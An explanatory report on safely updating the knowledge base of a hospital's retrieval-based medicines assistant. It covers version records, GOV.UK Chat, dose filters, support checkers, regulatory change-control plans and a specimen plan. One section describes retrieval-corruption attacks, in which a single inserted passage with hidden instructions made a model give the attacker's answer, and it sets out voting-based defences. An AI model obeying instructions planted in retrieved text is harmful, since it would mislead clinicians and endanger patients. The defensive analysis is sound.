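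Whenever someone publishes a document, the software saves a checkpoint listing the current version and hash of every published document. When an assistant reads a document, the log records its version and the current checkpoint. An investigator can use these records to recover the documents as they stood in June. The standard log entry doesn't include the finished prompt or the generator's version, so the hospital would have to record those separately.

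To test the effect of old versions, Sulpovar and colleagues wrote outdated copies of six documents and asked 30 questions about facts that differed between the old and current versions.

| How the software found documents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| By category labels, current documents only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| By keywords, current and outdated documents | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| By keywords, current documents only | 27 of 30 (90%) |

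This is weak evidence for document control. The two keyword searches differed only in whether they included outdated documents, and the one that excluded them scored one answer lower, which could easily be chance. Outdated documents did cause at least one error, when the model confidently described an error format that the current standard had replaced. The category labels did well partly because they pointed to the right kind of document, which a nurse typing a question would not do. Ouyang and colleagues' much larger experiment with outdated passages is better evidence for keeping old versions out of ordinary searches.

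Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 searches 20 times each on 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but an approximate vector index returned varying sets for 40 of the searches. The researchers had rebuilt the vector index every five runs, adding the documents in a different order each time, and had set it to examine very few candidates. The result therefore shows how much two builds can differ, which is useful for record-keeping. It is compatible with Wang and Tallent's finding that builds with fixed seeds behave identically.

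An archive of documents may thus not be enough to recreate an old index, so the hospital should save the index too. This takes little storage. With 10,000 passages, 1,024 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 41 megabytes. Saving a copy on each of 250 working days would need about 10 gigabytes a year.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government's public chatbot answers questions from the guidance pages on its website, GOV.UK, and these pages change daily. Its index held about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, according to an official record that DSIT, the science and technology department, published in October 2025.

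The service updates its knowledge base automatically, without separate approval for each change. The technical documentation, *govuk-chat*, explains that the publishing system sends the chatbot's software a message whenever a page changes. Messages can arrive out of order, so the software first checks that it doesn't already have a newer version. If someone has withdrawn the page, the software deletes its passages. Otherwise it splits the new text at its headings, so that an inserted sentence changes only the passage under its own heading. It then calculates new vectors only for the passages that changed.

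The documentation describes no test of the chatbot's answers between a page's publication and its use. According to the documentation, the software retries a message after an error that its developers anticipated, but discards it after any other error because a developer will need to fix the code. The old version of the page could then stay in the index until someone resent the new one. A hospital chatbot with the same design could keep answering 40 mg after a failed update, so the hospital should compare the versions in its index with its register every day.

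The Government Digital Service, which runs the chatbot, evaluates it separately from these updates. *govuk-chat-opensearch* explains that software copies the live index every night and that staff can restore the copy on a test server. Each night's copy replaces the last, so staff have to save any they want to keep. They can run several saved copies side by side and switch between them by changing the index name. They could measure the effect of a month of edits by putting the same questions to last month's index and today's, much as Ning and Li did with a growing collection.

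A separate tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, compares expected and actual outputs for one component at a time. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes expert reviews and automatic monitoring that flags possible problems in live answers for people to check. The retriever gives extra weight to more current pages.

According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The service reached the public in stages, starting with a web pilot of 10,136 users and then a pilot of 641 in the government's app. The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and Hargrove (2026),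 in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, announced the full launch in May, after more than 15,000 further questions. These stages tested the software, but an edited page becomes available to every user as soon as the software has indexed it, with no staged release.

At the launch, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although parents can lose their eligibility at £100,000. An outsider can't tell whether the retriever failed to find the limit or the generator failed to use it. The service keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, so its staff may be able to find out.

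Indexing pages immediately makes sense for GOV.UK because the chatbot would contradict the website if staff held back each new page for testing. Users also get links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. A hospital could copy the practice of saving indexes and splitting pages at headings, but it should not let an untested update change the answers about dangerous doses.

### When waiting is the greater risk

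A slow approval procedure keeps documents in use after they are known to be wrong. Suppose the medicines regulator announces that 40 mg of drug A has caused deaths and that the 20 mg limit applies at once. If staff ask about the dose ten times a week and the approval committee takes two weeks, the assistant will give about 20 answers that everyone responsible knows are dangerous.

Withdrawing a document can be quick. For GOV.UK Chat, staff add the page's identifier to an exclusion list and run one command that deletes its passages, according to *govuk-chat*. They might do this if a page contained personal information. The hospital would have to withdraw the handout and the ward protocol as well as the old guideline. It should add the new limit in the same step, because a generator given no passage on the dose may still give 40 mg from its training.

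Most of the important checks are quick enough to keep. Confirming the announcement with the regulator takes one phone call, and comparing the prompts and reading 22 changed answers takes less than half an hour. A second pharmacist then approves the snapshot, and the correction could reach the wards within an hour or two.

The committee meeting, the random sample of staff questions and the slower search for contradictions can follow over the next few days. Until these are done, the hospital should treat the snapshot as provisional and keep the previous baseline for comparison. It should restrict the fast route to errors that could injure a patient, and record every use. If staff use the fast route for half of all updates, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow.

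## Can safeguards limit the harm from an update that was not fully tested?

An urgent correction can reach the wards before anyone has tested the assistant on a random sample of staff questions or finished looking for contradictions. Until that work is done, the hospital depends on safeguards that act when a nurse asks a question. Software can check each answer before the nurse sees it, the nurse can check the answer against its source, and the assistant can combine passages in a way that limits the influence of any single passage.

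### A simple checker around a complex component

The Simplex architecture is one way to safely use a component that is too complicated to verify. As *GURU* (2026) describes it, the unverified component controls the system only while the system stays well within safe limits. Near those limits, a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified fallback. Engineers have used this pattern in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing when complete verification isn't feasible.

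The hospital's dose filter is a checker of this kind. The assistant writes an answer, and ordinary code finds the dose and looks up the drug's limit in a table. If the dose is too high, the code withholds the answer and shows the approved guideline instead. Ideally, the filter would work regardless of what had changed in the assistant or its knowledge base.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this is true for machines whose actions must pass a gate. The gate needs a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one. The component that proposes actions, which they too call a generator, must have no way around the gate, and the fallback must be safe. The chance of an unsafe outcome is then at most

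Σ αₜ + η

where αₜ limits the chance that the permitted set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η limits the chance that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong. Neither term depends on the generator, so the limit still holds if someone replaces it.

In the hospital, the permitted set is every dose up to the limit in the table. If the table still gives 40 mg for drug A, the filter will pass the old answer, so the update has to include the table too. Checking one row is much easier than checking 10,000 passages, but the filter can catch only excessive doses, so it would miss the loss of the painkiller warning from the answer on drug B.

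Testing each proposed answer separately gives weaker protection if the software runs the generator again after a rejection. Each retry gives a bad answer another chance to pass, just as repeating a test does for a bad snapshot. As Wan and colleagues point out, a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad answer becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. The increase is smaller when attempts are similar, because they tend to pass or fail together, but the hospital should still allow few retries.

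Checks on the meaning of text lack the formal guarantees of a verified controller. *ADMITBench* (2026) makes this point about its use of the Simplex idea to judge industrial advice from language models. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes to cloud systems and likewise notes that the gate's judgements of meaning are probabilistic.

### Checking an answer against its sources

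A support checker is a model that judges whether a source supports a statement, the same judgement that the RAGAS faithfulness score relies on. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, tests such checkers on 29,320 human-labelled claims. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported that its system reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on this benchmark, about the same as the best published system. This figure is the average of the 81.9% of supported claims that the system accepted and the 77.2% of unsupported claims that it caught. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

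The system combines three models. One of them alone accepted more supported claims (89.1%) than the combination but caught fewer unsupported ones (66.6%). All the leading checkers did worse on long news articles paired with mostly correct summaries. GauntletScore had the best result there but caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. Prescribing guidelines are also long, and a single wrong detail in an answer based on one can matter just as much.

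Suppose 5% of the hospital's answers contain an unsupported claim and the average rates apply to whole answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 950 supported answers | 172 | 778 |
| 50 unsupported answers | 39 | 11 |

Fewer than one in five flagged answers would have anything wrong with them. At 100,000 questions a year, staff would see about 58 flags a day and might soon ignore them. If the software instead regenerated every flagged answer, the checker would pass one of three independent unsupported attempts 54% of the time.

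Ordinary code can look up each cited document in the hospital's register and withhold the answer if the document has expired or been withdrawn. This would catch a deleted guideline whose passages were still in the index. It is also safer than leaving the generator to judge whether a source is current. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, swapping the dates of correct and outdated web pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, even though the text stayed the same. Swapping the web domains of genuine and deliberately misleading pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

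Conflicts between sources are harder to judge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs a checker to report a conflict when some passages establish a claim and others contradict it, unless something in the passages resolves the disagreement. A later date, a published correction, or a sign that the passages concern different things could resolve it. The last exception matters for drug A, because a maximum of 10 mg for children does not contradict a maximum of 20 mg for adults.

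Hu and colleagues had a model screen each document for relevance and reliability before answering. When some documents were fabricated and web addresses were visible, screening raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. On a natural mixture of outdated and off-target pages, screening lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 52.8%, a difference of only four questions. With a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, screening the set that included fabricated documents lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%. A hospital would have to test a screening step on its own assistant before relying on it.

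When a check fails, the assistant can decline to answer. The nurse still needs the dose, so the software should show the current guideline or the on-duty pharmacist's phone number. If the assistant declines too often, nurses will go back to whatever they used before, which may be the old training handout.

All of these checks can pass a wrong answer. If the top five passages are all old, they support an answer of 40 mg, as they did under the faithfulness score, and none of them contradicts it. The register will also list them as current if nobody has recorded that the new guideline replaces them.

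A better model would not solve this problem. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for any checker facing two situations that require opposite decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of passing something unsafe, β is the chance of withholding something safe, and δ measures how much the checker's information differs between safe and unsafe situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 40 mg was the right answer last month but is wrong today, and the checker receives the same question, passages and answer both times, δ is 0. A checker that passed 95% of such answers last month will then pass at least 95% of them today. To do better, it needs other information, such as an accurate register or a separate search for newer documents.

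### Review by the people who read the answers

Many assistants show their sources and tell users to check them. Court cases provide some indirect evidence that this safeguard can fail even with lawyers, who are responsible for what they file and should easily catch a citation to a case that does not exist. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one of them, a firm's AI tool had produced nine citations, eight of them fictitious, and the court sanctioned three attorneys.

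These cases show that trained people with a professional duty to check sometimes don't. They don't show how often people catch errors, because nobody counted the false citations that lawyers removed before filing. In September 2026 a US appeals court proposed a rule requiring a person to verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

Checking a source may also help a nurse less than a lawyer. A lawyer who looks up an invented case won't find it, but a nurse who opens the training handout will find 40 mg in a real hospital document, which makes the wrong answer more convincing. When the answer on drug B leaves out its warning, the nurse has no citation to open. People can overlook an omission for years, as they did with the missing thyroid reminders at Brigham and Women's Hospital.

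The hospital could measure how often its own nurses catch errors. Pharmacists could plant three kinds of error in a set of practice answers (unsupported doses, superseded sources and missing warnings) and count how many of each kind the nurses catch. Nurses will probably be more alert in an exercise than on a night shift, so the results would overstate how many errors they catch in practice. Without this measurement, the hospital has no good basis for assuming that its staff will catch a given share of errors.

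### Answering from each passage separately

Someone might also deliberately add a false document, which is in effect an unauthorised update and can succeed with very little text. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, put one malicious passage among ten. When that passage contained hidden instructions, Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of one set of questions about recent news.

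The RobustRAG defence has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, most simply by a vote. Suppose four of the five passages on drug A give 20 mg and one gives 40 mg. An attacker inserts passages that give 40 mg, and in the worst case each one replaces a passage that gives 20 mg.

| | Votes for 20 mg | Votes for 40 mg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 1 | 20 mg |
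| One inserted passage | 3 | 2 | 20 mg |
| Two inserted passages | 2 | 3 | 40 mg |

The right answer wins the vote if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of inserted passages. With one inserted passage, the four genuine ones split 3 to 1 in favor of the right answer, a lead of two that one more vote cannot overturn. The inserted passage gets only one vote however it is worded, because the generator reads each passage separately. In an ordinary prompt, the generator reads all five together, so one passage can contain an instruction to ignore the other four.

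Answers in prose need a different method, because the same dose can be written as "20 mg" or "twenty milligrams a day". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough of the answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. Xiang and colleagues could then calculate, for each question, the worst answer that any single inserted passage could cause. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

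| Task | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed against one malicious passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers about recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly on short answers but by almost ten points on biographies, which are closer to what a nurse would read. Reducing an answer to keywords could easily lose the exception in "20 mg, except for patients on drug B". RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, depending on the task and method. In practice, it did better against attacks than the guarantee requires. With hidden instructions in one passage, it answered 64% of the news questions correctly, compared with 1% for ordinary retrieval.

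*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the loss of information. It also gets an answer from each document separately, but then uses a small model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents to break ties, and gives their full text to the generator.

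They prove that the chance of a malicious document entering the set becomes very small as the number of retrieved documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the contradiction model makes few enough errors. When eight of ten documents are sound, the model must report a false contradiction between two sound answers less than 6.25% of the time. The model they used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test of sentence pairs. That test also counts other kinds of error, so the model might still meet the condition, but the hospital would have to check. The hospital's five passages may also be too few for a result that relies on retrieving many documents.

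*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages instead of single passages. It chooses a group whose vectors lie close to those of more than half of all the groups. The paper proves a limit on how far corrupted texts can move the combined vector, but this does not ensure a correct answer. The guarantee also depends on most groups being clean, meaning that they contain no malicious passages. Ten passages taken in pairs form 45 groups. If two passages are malicious, 28 groups are clean, which is a majority. If three are malicious, only 21 are clean and the guarantee fails. On one set of questions with 20% of the retrieved texts corrupted, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

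### When the correct document is outnumbered

All three methods favour the majority, which is a problem if the majority is out of date. On the day the new guideline arrives, the top five passages may include one with 20 mg and four older ones with 40 mg, so the vote is 4 to 1 for the wrong dose. A guarantee that no single passage can change the answer also stops the hospital's own correction from changing it. In an ordinary prompt, the generator would receive both doses and might use the newer one.

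Relying on dates would make the system vulnerable to attackers again. Xiang and colleagues ignore dates because an attacker can fake them, and Tan and colleagues describe an attack that uses a false document to present the correct answer as outdated and supply an invented replacement. A real correction would read much the same. To tell them apart, the software needs a record of who approved each document, which the text can't provide.

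The four old passages are also weaker evidence than they appear. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports a proof that when language models tend to make the same errors, majority voting can systematically produce a wrong answer. The same can happen with documents. If the ward protocol, the handout and the leaflets all took their figure from the old guideline, they amount to one source. GauntletScore counts evidence with a common origin only once, which in that case would make the hospital's vote 1 to 1.

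The hospital could then give the approved guideline priority over all other documents. That would settle the dose correctly, but anyone able to mark a document as an approved guideline could control the answer, so protection would again depend on document approval. For dangerous doses, it may be better not to settle disagreements by vote. The software could instead show the current guideline and alert a pharmacist whenever the separate answers give different doses. Soon after an update, a 4 to 1 split may well mean that someone corrected one document and missed the copies.

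### Guarantees about the average error rate

Other methods limit how often an assistant will be wrong overall. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) measures the error rate on a sample of past cases and calculates an upper limit on the rate for future cases at a chosen level of confidence. If the hospital found 8 wrong answers in a random sample of 400, or 2%, the formula would give a limit of about 3.7% with 90% confidence.

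How useful the limit is depends on how an error is defined. Kang and colleagues scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. If 40 is the wrong number, "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" still shares six of its seven words with the correct sentence, so its error score would be only 0.14. A hospital should have pharmacists mark each answer right or wrong instead.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal filtering, in which software splits each answer into claims, scores how well the reference text supports each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, a team finds, for each of a set of past questions, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. With 400 questions and a target of 95%, the team sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses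 the 381st. All the remaining claims should then be true in at least 95% of future answers.

If filtering removes every claim from an answer, the empty answer still counts as fully true under this rule. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets produced many empty or useless answers. Filtering also cannot restore a missing warning, and it may delete one that scored poorly. Small specialised models scored claims about as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

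Both methods assume that past and future cases are alike, in the sense that reordering them would not change their probabilities. An update can break this assumption, because the past cases came from the old documents. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of breaking it. When they set the threshold using claims written by a different language model, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the past cases raised the share again, but many more answers were empty.

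*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that such a shift requires recalibration, which means labelling new cases and setting the threshold again. If a language model does the labelling, the model's mistakes carry over into the guarantee, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges. Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over all questions, a limitation that *ConRAD* (2026) discusses for database searches. If 1% of the hospital's questions concern drug A, the assistant could answer all of them wrong and still meet a 95% target.

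Kang and colleagues extended their limit to cases where the future differs from the past by a known amount. They measure the difference by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. In their experiments, the limit remained informative up to a distance of about 0.2. They changed only the mix of questions, not the documents, but one can apply the limit to an update by treating the retrieved passages as part of each case. If an update changes the prompt for a share s of questions, the distance is at most √s. The distance could therefore reach 0.1 for an update that affects 1% of questions, and 0.2 for one that affects 4%.

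With 8 errors in 400 cases and a distance of 0.1, the formula raises the hospital's limit from 3.7% to about 32%. The figure is so high because it has to cover every possible change of that size, and because 400 cases are few for such a general calculation. The hospital can get a lower limit by comparing old and new prompts for the questions in its log to find which 1% the update affected. Even if all those answers became wrong, the overall limit would rise only to 4.7%, provided that the correct answers to all the other questions had stayed the same.

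## Which document updates can regulators approve in advance?

The hospital can decide how to test a new guideline unless its medicines assistant is a regulated medical device. In that case, a regulator approved the assistant with one set of documents and may want to review changes to them. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. A maker that changes a device significantly generally has to apply again. The review of one AI device took three months, according to a database record from the FDA (2026). During a review that long, nurses would still be reading the guideline's old 40 mg limit for drug A.

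A predetermined change control plan can avoid the delay. In the plan, the maker describes certain future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews it along with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. US law has provided for such plans since December 2022.

### What goes into a plan

The current US guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which the December 2024 edition explains in detail.

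| Part | What it contains | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate | "Replace a dosing guideline with the issuer's new version" |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test each change against set criteria and release it | Compare prompts, then read the changed answers |
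| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | A new guideline could push a warning out of another answer |

These plans are for changes that would otherwise need a new application but don't alter the device's intended use. If a change is too small to need an application, the maker documents it in its quality system.

The FDA wants the maker to compare each modified version with both the original device and the last modified one. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues called bio-creep. If a change fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A maker that departs from its plan and keeps selling the device will generally be breaking the law.

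In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the source of correct answers) from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change. If the hospital's protocol specified the 400 approved answers, replacing "40 mg" with "20 mg" in one of them could also require a new application. The protocol should instead specify the procedure pharmacists use to revise the answers.

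The 2024 edition does not mention retrieval, knowledge bases or language models, and most of its advice concerns retraining. Its closest parallel to a document update is an example about software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The maker wants to support more smartphones but can't list phones that don't exist yet, so its plan sets minimum camera specifications and a minimum performance, and the maker may add any phone that meets both. The hospital can't list future guidelines either, but its plan would have to rely much more on testing, because camera specifications are measurable and nobody can write an equivalent specification for what a guideline may say.

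### Plans that already exist

UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, has an authorised plan. In June 2026 its maker announced that the FDA had cleared UpDoc, which it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods, a law firm, dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the announcement might concern a newer version than the one in the public record.

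In that record, the software computes insulin instructions from limits a clinician sets, and any change under the plan must preserve the fixed dosing logic. This resembles the checked table of maximum doses the hospital could keep separate from its prose. Innolitics mentions no permitted changes to documents.

Most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA's public database records whether a device has one, but someone would have to read the published summaries to learn whether any authorised plan covers document updates.

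The rules may become clearer. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. It contains 26 questions, some about monitoring after release, and the FDA invited comments until 19 October. Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lists retrieval strategies among the components of such devices. The firm expects the responses to influence how the FDA handles changes to these devices.

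### What a UK workshop made of document updates

The UK had no formal rules for these plans when the MHRA ran the second phase of its AI Airlock, a programme that explores regulation using real products. Draft legislation that appeared during that phase would allow plans only for devices that an outside approved body assesses. This excludes Class I, the lowest-risk class, where makers certify their own products.

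On 11 February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers to discuss the plans. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not the agency's policy. Participants felt that the significance of a change depends on its technical size and also on who uses the device, what they use it for, and what happens to patients. They were fairly comfortable with small changes to prompts if these were well documented and within set limits. They thought switching to another version of the underlying language model would usually fall outside a plan.

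They also considered adding trusted documents to the information a model receives. They thought this could be an important improvement but would probably still need structured evaluation. The lost warning on drug B supports that view.

Participants strongly agreed that small changes can add up to a large one. They wanted a plan to define how the maker tracks successive updates and when their combined effect requires a new assessment, but they did not settle on a threshold. They also felt that a plan should exclude any change whose effects the maker can't adequately monitor, but they did not define adequate monitoring. For the hospital, a strict version of this rule could exclude many changes, since a missing warning produces no error message and often no complaint.

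A fixed set of test questions becomes less representative as a product covers more subjects, but changing the set also changes the standard that the regulator agreed to. The hospital's 400 questions have this problem whenever a new guideline introduces a drug that none of them mentions.

### NHS England's trial of a plan

NHS England tried out a plan on a tool called Safe Summarisation and gives its account in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The tool drafts a summary of the notes from one patient's hospital stay for a clinician to check. Unlike a retrieval assistant, it doesn't have to find the right passages among thousands of documents. The plan is still relevant because it permitted updates to the "retrieval and accessible corpus", meaning reference material that the tool could consult.

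The team used synthetic patient notes in a simulated hospital. A language model scored the summaries for qualities such as completeness and readability. To compare scores before and after most of the changes, the team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_before(x) − F_after(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of summaries that score x or less. A large D shows that the scores have shifted, but not whether the shift matters to a patient.

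| Change | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | More complete and better grounded in the notes, with no score significantly worse | More complete and concise, but less readable |
| Prompt tells the model it is a senior consultant | More complete and concise | More complete; the gain in conciseness was not significant |
| Prompt tells the model it is an administrative assistant | More readable | More readable |
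| A new disease appears in the notes | A visible drop in quality | No visible drop until the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes |

The first row shows why a plan needs firm rules for failures. The new model failed the team's own criterion that no score should get significantly worse. The team read examples and found that the model seemed to be packing more information into each summary, and concluded that people still have to judge what a change in the scores means. That is reasonable, but a maker that can explain away any failed criterion after seeing the result has not really agreed to a limit. The plan should therefore name who may accept such a trade-off and on what grounds.

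The completeness scores also varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the same system 500 times. Nobody had calibrated the model that did the scoring. The team therefore turned to a second method, in which clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question from the full notes and again from the summary, and software compares the two answers. If the notes contain the answer and the summary doesn't, the question scores zero. The hospital could use this method to look for omissions, with questions such as "Which painkiller should this patient avoid?"

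The new disease test is the closest of these tests to a document update, so it matters most for retrieval assistants, but it has the least evidence of any part of the trial. The scores did not reveal the new disease at first because the summariser could infer much of the meaning from context, and the scoring model had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. The planned remedy was to give the tool reference material about the disease. NHS England's conclusions mention a return to baseline performance, but the account of this test gives no figures for it.

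NHS England called its framework plausible but not proven in live conditions. It also intends to certify the tool as a Class I device, so under the draft UK legislation the tool would not qualify for the kind of plan it was used to test.

### Planned changes in European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the intended purpose that was assessed also counts.

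This gives providers a reason to describe document updates at the start. If the hospital's first assessment had covered replacing dosing guidelines and the tests for each replacement, the new limit for drug A would probably not be a substantial modification. Offering patients at home an assistant meant for doctors and nurses would probably count as a substantial modification.

Article 43 gives more explicit protection to changes that the provider determined in advance and included in its technical documentation, but it refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release. It's unclear whether that phrase covers a system whose documents change but whose model doesn't. A cautious provider would rely on the general definition instead.

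As passed, the Act applied these requirements to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

At least one comparable product, Prof. Valmed, is already on the European market. It is an assistant that answers from a medical database, and it has the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the EU. A buyer can't tell from the mark alone which changes the maker may make to that database without another assessment.

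The rules for drug factories may turn out stricter. The July 2025 draft of Annex 22 would keep language models out of critical uses. It would allow them in non-critical uses if trained staff take responsibility for checking that each output is suitable. The draft covers only static models, meaning those that don't take in new data and adapt during use. An assistant with a fixed model and changing documents doesn't clearly count as either static or adaptive.

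### Is a new guideline a change to the device?

Before asking for approval in advance, the hospital needs to know whether replacing a guideline changes the device. There is a reasonable case that it doesn't, because the retriever and generator are the device and the documents are its input. NHS England's summariser reads new patient notes every day, and nobody would call each note a modification. A hospital library also doesn't ask a regulator before it replaces a textbook. On this view, the regulator approved a tool that answers from the hospital's current guidelines, so updating them is ordinary use. Treating each edit as a modification could also make patients less safe by leaving outdated doses in the guidelines for longer.

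The opposing argument is that changing a document can change what the nurse reads. A patient's notes affect only that patient's summary, while a guideline can affect every answer on its subject until somebody removes it. In the US, a maker must generally apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a guideline update that halves a maximum dose could do that. The tests that supported the original approval also used the original documents, and AutoMedica found that a different set of documents can change the failure rate substantially.

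The second view seems stronger for updates that can alter advice about dangerous drugs, but excessive for the rest. Engineers verify navigation software together with its data, but nobody has verified the generator for every document it might read. Still, an edit that leaves every prompt in last year's log unchanged gives a regulator almost nothing to assess. Classifying updates by their effect on answers makes more sense than treating all document updates the same way.

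| Update | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a leaflet | Record it; no plan needed |
| Lower the adult maximum for drug A | A reasonable candidate for a plan |
| Add the first guidelines for children to an assistant approved for adults | A new assessment |

The last row follows the workshop, where participants agreed that moving from adults to children would probably be a significant change.

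All of this assumes the assistant is a medical device, which isn't certain. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software falls outside that definition, as Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. An assistant outside the definition wouldn't need an FDA-approved plan, but it could still show a nurse the wrong dose.

### A specimen plan for the hospital

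The plan below is a sketch of what the hospital might propose. No regulator has approved these thresholds.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Helps doctors, nurses and pharmacists find the hospital's current advice on medicines for adults |
| Permitted updates | Replace a guideline or leaflet with the issuer's new version, for the same drugs and patients; withdraw a document; correct a ward protocol to match an approved guideline |
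| Excluded updates | New patient groups or users; documents from new issuers; changes to the generator, embedding model, prompt or k; any update that changes the prompts for more than 10% of logged questions |
| Expected answers | Two pharmacists revise them from the new document before seeing the assistant's answers |
| Test of dangerous doses | Pharmacists read the answer to every affected question on the high-risk list; none may be wrong |
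| Test of other answers | Pharmacists read 95 affected questions drawn at random from the log, or all of them if there are fewer; at most one may be wrong |
| Failed test | The update stays out; staff record the failure, find the cause and test the corrected update on new questions |
| Cumulative limit | For each update, multiply the share of logged questions affected by 5%. When the total since the last full test reaches half a percentage point, test 400 new questions from the whole log; if more than three answers are wrong, stop updates and investigate |
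| Rollback | Restore the previous snapshot after any confirmed wrong answer about a dangerous dose that the update caused. If that would bring back a superseded dose, remove only the faulty documents |
| Notice to users | Show a message for two weeks on answers about any drug whose dose has changed |

One error in 95 test questions gives a 95% upper limit of just under 5% on the failure rate among affected questions. Sixty questions without an error would give the same limit with fewer answers to check. But an assistant that answers 99.5% of affected questions correctly would fail the 60-question test about 26% of the time and the 95-question test only about 8% of the time. The hospital has to choose between the tests beforehand, because the calculated limit would no longer hold if it added 35 questions only after seeing an error in the first 60.

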